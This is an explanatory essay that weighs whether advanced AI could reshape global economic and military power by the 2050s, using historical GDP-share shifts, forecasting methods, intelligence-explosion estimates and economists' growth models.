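# Could advanced AI upend the world order within a generation? The arguments, the expert forecasts and how far to trust them

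## What the claim says and how fast world orders have changed before

The world order is the distribution of economic and military power among states, together with the alliances and institutions that rest on it. Some researchers, economists and officials think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change that distribution within about a generation, faster than steam or electricity did. They usually compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when a few countries in Europe and North America pulled away from the rest of the world in what historians call the Great Divergence. The White House Council of Economic Advisers raised the possibility of a second divergence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, because it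 would bring explosive growth and a very different world. The strong form of the claim is mostly about AGI.

### The claim in a form that could be wrong

The claim that AI could "upend" the world order can be tested only if it specifies a size, a date and a cause. The size can be based on the change across the two world wars, when the United States' share of world output rose by about eight percentage points, from 19.1% in 1913 to 27.3% in 1950, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* A testable version of the claim is that by the mid-2050s, mainly because of AI, one country's share of world output will have risen or fallen by at least eight percentage points, or the power of some states to coerce others will have changed as much as it did in the world wars.

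*The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026) uses data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to put China at 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States at 14.6%. These shares are at purchasing power parity, which values goods at common prices, so a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as the same haircut in Chicago. For the claim to hold on this measure, the US share would have to rise above roughly 23%, or China's above roughly 28%, or a share somewhere would have to fall by as much. The IMF projects no such change by 2030, when it puts the United States at 13.9% and China at 20.4%.

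Anyone testing the claim has to choose a measure first. The United States still has the largest economy at market exchange rates, which CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP* describes as the more useful measure for comparing countries' economic power.

Coercive power has no such series, only cruder signs: whether a state can hold its territory, keep its allies and refuse a rival's demands. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The claim that AI could upend the world order requires far less than that, since the end of the Soviet Union changed the world order without giving anyone world domination.

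Getting from better software to a new world order takes four steps:

1. Capable AI arrives. Progress could stall instead, or systems could stay brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others.
2. Research and economic growth speed up. They may not, if experiments, power stations or regulators set the pace however much thinking is on hand.
3. The gains go mainly to some countries. This fails if the rest can soon buy, copy or steal the technology, much as other countries had begun to emulate British industry by the late nineteenth century, according to *British Economic Growth and Development*.
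4. The leaders turn their gains into power over others. Rivals with nuclear weapons may be able to refuse, and a rich country may not try.

Richer countries have sometimes had less coercive power than poorer ones. In 1992, Japan produced 8.2% of world output and Russia 4.9%, according to Sanyal and colleagues' figures, but Russia had inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and Japan had no nuclear weapons.

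Because each step depends on the ones before it, the probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks each step is 70% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, should put the whole chain at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. So a person can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion is unlikely. This figure is a little too low, since a state might gain a military edge from AI without an economic boom at home. But most published forecasts cover only the arrival of capable AI, and even a confident date for that leaves the other three steps uncertain.

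### How fast power has moved before

The table lists seven large shifts in output. The last row uses the IMF data in Sanyal and colleagues, and the others use Maddison's table. The fourth column gives the average change per 30 years.

| Shift | Years | Share of world output | Points per 30 years | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's decline | 1820–1870 | 32.9% to 17.2% | −9 | industry elsewhere, civil war |
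| Britain's industrialisation | 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.1% | +2 | new technology |
| America's industrialisation | 1870–1913 | 8.9% to 19.1% | +7 | new technology, population growth |
| United States across the world wars | 1913–1950 | 19.1% to 27.3% | +7 | war |
| Japan's recovery | 1950–1973 | 3.0% to 7.7% | +6 | rebuilding, borrowed technology |
| Soviet Union and its successor states | 1973–1998 | 9.4% to 3.4% | −7 | stagnation, political collapse |
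| China's rise | 1992–2025 | 4.0% to 19.6% | +14 | market reform, borrowed technology |

Only China moved at least eight points in 30 years, once down and once up. But the older numbers are somewhat doubtful. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, Maddison had to make strong assumptions about relative prices, and the two series disagree even about recent history. His estimate for China in 1998 is 11.5%, while the IMF's for 2000 is 6.7%, a gap bigger than Britain's entire gain between 1820 and 1870.

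Britain is the usual example, and its rise was slower than its reputation suggests. Its share of world output roughly tripled over 170 years, from 2.9% in 1700 to 9.1% in 1870, its peak among the years Maddison covers. Forethought gives an eightfold rise "during the industrial revolution", which matches Maddison's figures only if the count starts in 1500. The difference matters because Forethought applies the eightfold rise to the United States, which it takes to have about 25% of world output today, and arrives at about 70%. If American output only tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 25:75 to 75:75, giving the United States half of world output.

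Shares of world manufacturing shifted faster. Britain made 4.3% of the world's manufactured goods in 1800 and 19.9% in 1860, an average gain of about eight percentage points every 30 years, according to a table in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. The combined share of China and South Asia fell from 53% to 28% over the same period, and to 8% by 1900. Because factories also made guns and steamships, Britain's military lead was much greater than one would expect from its share of total output. An AI-led shift could likewise be far along in a few industries, or in weapons, while the totals for whole economies still looked ordinary.

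The United States came closest to industrialising its way to the top in a generation. Its share rose by ten points in 43 years, partly because its population grew. By 1913 it had also overtaken Britain in output per head, according to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*. Industrialisation did eventually open enormous gaps between countries, but this took 130 years. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950.

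War shifted economic power faster. Between 1913 and 1950, Germany's share of world output fell from 8.8% to 5.0% and Britain's from 8.3% to 6.5%, while America's rose. That 37-year span also includes the 1920s and the Depression, so the figures understate how abruptly the fighting itself changed these shares.

The end of the European empires hardly shows up in figures for national output. At its nineteenth-century peak, the British Empire produced almost a quarter of world output, most of it outside Britain, according to the figures in Bursa's *How Economic Powers Have Changed in 200 Years*. India alone accounted for 12.2% in 1870, more than Britain did. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, much of Africa followed around 1960, and Portugal gave up Angola and Mozambique in 1975. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and 144 thirty years later. Over roughly the same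 period, Britain lost command over other people's territory, labour and armies, but its own share of world output fell by little more than two percentage points from 1950 to 1973.

The Soviet collapse was quicker still. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet military alliance in eastern Europe) dissolved in July 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had broken into fifteen states. Output then fell, and in 1998 the combined economies of the successor states were a quarter smaller than the Soviet economy had been in 1973. A rival's new technology did not directly cause the collapse, although the cost of keeping up with richer rivals was one of the pressures on the Soviet system.

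China's rise is the fastest of the shifts in output, and the one that most complicates the claim. Its leaders began market reforms in the late 1970s. The country had about 2% of world output in 1980, according to chinadata.pages.dev's *China Share of World GDP (PPP)*, a compilation of IMF figures, and its economy has grown by almost 9% a year on average since 1990, according to CSIS. Its share of world output rose by 14.5 percentage points in the 28 years from 1992 to 2020. The European Union's share fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, without a war on its territory or a collapse, because other economies grew faster. A shift of the required size can therefore happen without AI, which is why the claim has to be that AI is the main cause. China also grew largely by adopting technology that other countries had invented, whereas the usual argument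 about AI is that the country that invents it will pull ahead.

On these dates, the end of the European empires, the Soviet collapse and China's rise each took no more than 30 years. The two world wars, counted together from 1914 to 1945, took 31, which is close enough to include. War or political breakdown accounts for all of these except China's rise, which owed as much to reform as to machinery. No country in these cases raised its share of world output by eight percentage points in a generation by inventing a new technology. AI would have to do that for its pioneers, although steam did not do it for Britain. A handful of famous cases cannot rule that out, especially for a technology that might do research itself, but they do put the burden of proof on the people who expect it.

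### How forecasters put numbers on such claims

History gives only a rough idea of the odds, so much of the argument is about forecasts. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event by a set date, such as a 30% chance that some country will produce over 30% of world output in 2050. When the question is about timing, forecasters give a timeline, which spreads the probability over possible dates. Headlines usually report the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 75% by 2070 has a median of 2038. A headline of "AGI by 2038" would leave out the 25% chance they give to AGI arriving after 2070 or never.

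A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If it arrives by then, the forecaster puts the chance of a large shift of power by 2055 at 30%, and if it doesn't, at 4%. The overall probability of the shift is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 17%. A survey that covers only AGI's arrival provides the 50% figure but not the 30% or the 4%.

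Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

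The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over many questions. An 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Both measures need many settled questions. The claim about the world order will be settled only once, in the 2050s, so for now forecasters have to be judged on other questions, mostly with much shorter deadlines.

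### What AI can do in late 2026

The best AI systems can now complete some paid jobs from start to finish. The Remote Labor Index tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent gets credit for a project only if the result meets the standard expected of a commissioned professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, against 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), so the best system still fails on nearly six projects in ten. That same month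 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Two organisations that support computer-checked mathematics endorsed the proof a day after he announced it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Another common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warns that a long horizon doesn't mean an AI can take over whole jobs, because its tasks are mostly tidy software problems, while most jobs involve other people and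 goals that no program can score.

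## How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers do most of their work on computers, and much of it can be measured clearly, for example by how long a model takes to train. Partly for that reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). AI would then be doing the research that improves AI, so each improvement could speed up the next.

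AI could speed up its own development by taking over research tasks such as writing code and running experiments. That research would improve AI software, which here means everything except the chips, including the model's design, training method, data and surrounding tools. With better software, the same chips could run more copies of an AI, or a more capable one, giving the next round of research a larger or better workforce. If each round went faster than the last without any new chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Researchers concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

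AI could provide an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing to run than today's models. But Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

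### The condition for acceleration

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson express the balance between these two effects as a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves enough to help research just as much. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

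Suppose r is 1.2. One doubling of software then takes 1/1.2, or 0.83, doublings of the research total, so that total must grow by a factor of 2^0.83 = 1.78. Each software doubling therefore needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce has doubled, so the work takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows both cases, and the steady case where r is 1, assuming the first doubling takes 60 days.

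| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Second | 53 days | 60 days | 71 days |
| Third | 48 days | 60 days | 85 days |
| Fifth | 38 days | 60 days | 120 days |
| Seventh | 30 days | 60 days | 170 days |
| Doublings completed in a year | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Improvement from those doublings | 512-fold | 64-fold | 16-fold |

In the slowing case, software would improve about as much in the first year as it did each year around 2025, which Eth and Davidson roughly estimate at 16-fold, counting new abilities as well as efficiency. In the accelerating case, r has to fall at some point, because the formula for r = 1.2, taken literally, gives infinitely good software after about 550 days. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do, but nobody knows how far away those limits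 are.

### Where the estimates come from

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a figure they chose as the midpoint between two other estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the initial training. An informal analysis of prices found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every four months, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure of 4.5 months for training.

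Once AI can do all the research, Eth and Davidson expect the doubling time to drop to "a month or two", which would make progress three to six times as fast. They call this a ballpark figure and say they can only speculate. They base it on their judgement that millions of automated researchers would help a lot, and they don't use a formula to derive the figure from that judgement.

The estimates of r have more data behind them. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of people publishing on it. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is between 1 and 4. The upper part of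 that range allows for improvements that the data miss, such as better tools and new abilities, each of which they think could double r. Chan and colleagues cite newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1.

These estimates already account for the objection that ideas get harder to find. Economists have shown that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. The same is true of AI software, and r compares the growth in results with the growth in difficulty. Rising difficulty would rule out acceleration only if r were below 1, and most of the central estimates are above 1.

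These estimates may be too high, though. AI companies' computing power grew rapidly during the period studied, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research, and could make the estimates of r too high or too low.

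Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. That seems high, since Chan and colleagues themselves expect some researchers to duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

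### How much AI speeds up research now

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which open-source developers worked on real coding tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. He attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI. A later METR trial found developers 4% to 20% faster with AI. METR thought this was an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

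Trials of this kind come closest to measuring AI's effect, but they cover ordinary programming rather than research at the leading companies. Almost all the evidence on that research comes from the companies themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median answer was about four times as much, but that the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Redwood Research is more sceptical of the number in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic based much of its February 2026 risk assessment on an earlier survey, which had only 16 respondents according to METR (2026). METR concluded that this survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, the way Anthropic framed it and the difficulty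 of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The companies also count what their staff and AI systems produce:

- Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and AI wrote more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues.
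- By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too.

These numbers measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an increase of the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. His estimate would be close to 2 if AI code is also wordier than human code, as METR's early trial suggests. Among the ten developers who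 did tasks both with and without AI, the tasks done with AI had roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many added lines. Kwa stresses that this is his own view and that some colleagues disagree.

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than 2.5 times, because progress also depends on computing power. One formula that Kwa uses raises the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55 and the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. With the same computing power, 2.5 times the labour gives 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7 times the pace. Under this formula, researchers would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. Redwood Research guesses they would need to be about 5 times as productive, the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times, and Anthropic's statements imply something like 40. Because these figures differ so much, even a perfect measurement of researchers'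 productivity would leave the overall speed-up uncertain.

Anthropic's assessments of how much AI speeds up its progress have moved towards a doubling. In April 2026 it said AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then examined the company's internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

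According to AP (2026), METR's broader finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. AI may not account for all of that increase. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, and on his formula that alone would make progress 3^0.45, or 1.6 times, as fast. AI and everything else that changed over the year would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.2. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

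### Whether computing power would hold research back

Researchers test most new ideas by training models, which takes chips. Millions of automated researchers might therefore spend their time waiting for experiments to run. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is close to zero, more thinking is almost useless without more experiments.

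The best evidence comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the first empirical estimate of how easily leading AI companies can substitute labour for computing power in their research. It uses data on the companies' research computing and wages, and the result depends on the model. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that model, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, and AI's acceleration of its own development stalls unless computing power grows too. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

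A rough calculation shows why the size of experiments matters. It uses the formula with powers of 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for computing power, and assumes that both grew at the same rate in the years behind the estimate of r = 1.4. With chips held fixed, doubling the researchers would give 0.55 × 1.4 = 0.77 doublings of software, which is below 1, so progress would slow down. But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every software doubling lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, r returns to 1.4. If experiments have to get bigger fast enough to cancel that saving, r stays at 0.77.

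Eth and Davidson think researchers could find ways around the limit on computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power, so small tests can sometimes stand in for large ones. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it once the result was clear, or work on methods that need little computing. But relying on small tests is risky, because they would have understated the value of the transformer. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems right. It supports the claim that research will speed up as long as companies keep adding chips. The stronger claim, that software progress could accelerate rapidly without more chips, depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's models is more accurate.

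Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. A new method does little for the AI workforce until a model has been trained with it. If software doubled every month, researchers would make three doublings' worth of improvements during a three-month run. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of starting again, and more efficient training would make runs shorter. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time this could save.

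### Research tasks that resist automation

The parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 95% of research work instant and people still had to do the remaining 5% at their old pace, research could go at most 20 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its staff struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it. Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to whatever AI could not do, so those tasks would get up to 20 times as much human attention. That shift would let research reach the 20-fold limit, but research could go faster still only if AI learned to do some of the remaining tasks.

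More copies of the same AI would not help with that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds the distinction into a model in which research needs many different tasks and none can fully replace another. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, while capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The estimates of r discussed above come mostly from data on efficiency, so they are little help in predicting how quickly that share will shrink.

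The work left to people is largely judgement about which problems to study, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. To test its models' judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another AI, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

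At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what AI agents write. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. AI does far better when it has a goal and a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic says the 52-fold figure does not represent a speed-up in real training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

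## Whether AI would make economies grow much faster

Faster AI research would shift economic power only if it raised national output. Economists' estimates of that effect range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year to total growth of 30% a year or more. They differ partly because the low estimate covers a decade in which AI is not much better than it was in 2024, while the high one assumes AI that can replace people in nearly all work. But economists also disagree about how the same AI would affect growth.

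The table shows what three growth rates would mean if they lasted 25 years. Rich countries usually grow at about the rate in the first row, or a little less.

| Annual growth | Output after 25 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.1 times today's | 23 years |
| 10% | 11 times today's | 7 years |
| 30% | 706 times today's | 2.6 years |

The last row is the usual threshold for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts a year as explosive if world output is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

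A historic shift in countries' shares of world output would take much less than explosive growth. The US share would rise from 14.6% to 22.6% if the American economy grew about two percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for 25 years. Explosive growth that reached every country equally would not change the shares.

### How growth could accelerate

In an ordinary economy, output can buy more machines but not more people. A common formula for output multiplies labour to the power of 0.7 by machinery to the power of 0.3. Doubling the machinery alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The country then has twice as many machines to maintain and only 23% more output to pay for them. Adding machines alone therefore cannot sustain growth for long, and growth comes to depend on the size of the workforce and on new ideas, which also come from people.

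If AI and robots could do any job, a country could spend its output on more AI workers as well as more machines. Doubling both would double output, which would double the money available to invest again. Growth would then depend on how much of its output the country invested and on what an AI worker cost.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker, assuming AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. They calculate that to grow by 30% a year, a country would have to invest a share of its output equal to (cost per worker ÷ $150,000)^0.7. At $15,000, that share is 20%, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries and well below those in East Asia. The result requires no new technology after the AI itself, and it still holds with delays of a few years in building the AI workforce.

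It is much more sensitive to the cost per worker. At $50,000, the country would have to invest 46% of its output, and at $150,000, all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, not the body a robot would need to lay bricks.

New ideas would push growth higher still. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, which implies that doubling research eventually makes the whole economy 2^0.32, or 1.25, times as productive. An economy with twice the workers, machines and research would then produce 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as much. Because output more than doubles, the next doubling of inputs comes sooner, and growth keeps accelerating. Growth would accelerate even if doubling the workers and machines alone less than doubled output, as long as it multiplied output by more than 1.6.

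For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, argues that this loop made growth accelerate until about 1900, when population growth stopped keeping up with income. AI would restart the loop, because higher output would pay for more machines that produce ideas. Growth could also jump for a few years if AI quickly took over much of the economy's work, even if growth slowed afterwards.

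Erdil and Besiroglu see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. We can infer little about the 2050s from either figure. Erdil and Besiroglu take some objections seriously, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, but they complain that critics rarely calculate how much these obstacles would slow growth. They also think governments could hold AI back for long only by coordinating worldwide.

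### How the slowest task could hold growth back

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, provides numbers for one of the main objections. It describes the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, limits total output.

Suppose a third of a construction industry's costs go on desk work, such as drawings and permits, and two-thirds go on building. Let D and B be the amounts of desk work and building work, both equal to 1 today. If the two tasks are moderately hard to substitute for each other, output is 1 ÷ (⅓/D + ⅔/B), which also equals 1 today. If AI makes desk work ten times as plentiful and building stays the same, output rises to 1.43. With a hundred times as much desk work, output is 1.49. Even with unlimited desk work it is only 1.5, because the building work still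 has to be done, though better plans save the builders some time and materials.

The example uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another. The table applies their formula to three groups of tasks and shows how much output would grow if AI did those tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost.

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
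|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.007 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of output) | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all work | 2.7 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. The results in the table also depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were 1 or more, making any one of these groups of tasks free would make output infinite, which is one reason Jones and Tonetti think it must be below 1.

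These calculations assume that the amount of other work stays the same, so in the construction example the people who used to do desk work sit idle. If they all became equally good builders, building work would rise by half and output would reach 2.25 times today's level instead of 1.5. For the whole economy, at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, free cognitive work raises output by about 19% (they give 18%). If everyone released from cognitive work were just as productive elsewhere, the gain would be about 79%, or an extra 2.3% a year over 25 years. That is far below explosive growth, but it would be enough for the eight-point shift in shares if only one country had the technology. In practice, moving millions of people into other kinds of work would not go that smoothly.

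There is good historical evidence that weak links limit growth. Factories learned to make televisions cheaply, but hospitals and schools still need about as much labour as before, so they take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson found in US data that uneven innovation across industries had slowed total productivity growth.

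Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers move between tasks and lets AI help with research. They calibrate it to American history, in which machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth in the model speeds up as automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. How soon this matters depends on which part of history AI resembles:

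- If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

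The formula no longer describes a real economy when it predicts infinite income, but the second case still produces explosive growth within a generation. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

The model depends on a rough measurement. To measure the pace of past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also warn that their numbers may change, and the numbers have already changed. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an earlier version had output only 4% higher by 2040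 and an explosion becoming detectable some time after 2100.

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but question how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks, which by definition would remove most of the weak links. Coey thinks the dispute is largely about how much weak links limit growth.

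The hardest tasks to automate may be physical and personal. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If so, explosive growth would require good, cheap robots as well as very capable software, and people would have to accept robots in such jobs. But within 25 years, a few tasks that can never be automated would matter less than how fast the rest are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether or not 3% of tasks always need people.

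### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

Acemoglu's estimate is much lower because he asks a narrower question. In 2024 he calculated how much AI would add to total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, through the tasks he thought businesses could realistically hand over to it in the near term. He estimated about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over a decade. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he reasoned that most tasks exposed to AI were of low value, or AI could not yet do them reliably, or both.

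The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel accepted Acemoglu's general approach but disputed his assumptions about how many tasks AI could profitably do and how quickly businesses would adopt it. With their own assumptions, they estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, according to Karger and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti report Aghion and Bunel's main estimate as 0.7 points, about ten times Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel also expect the gain to be temporary unless AI starts to automate research.

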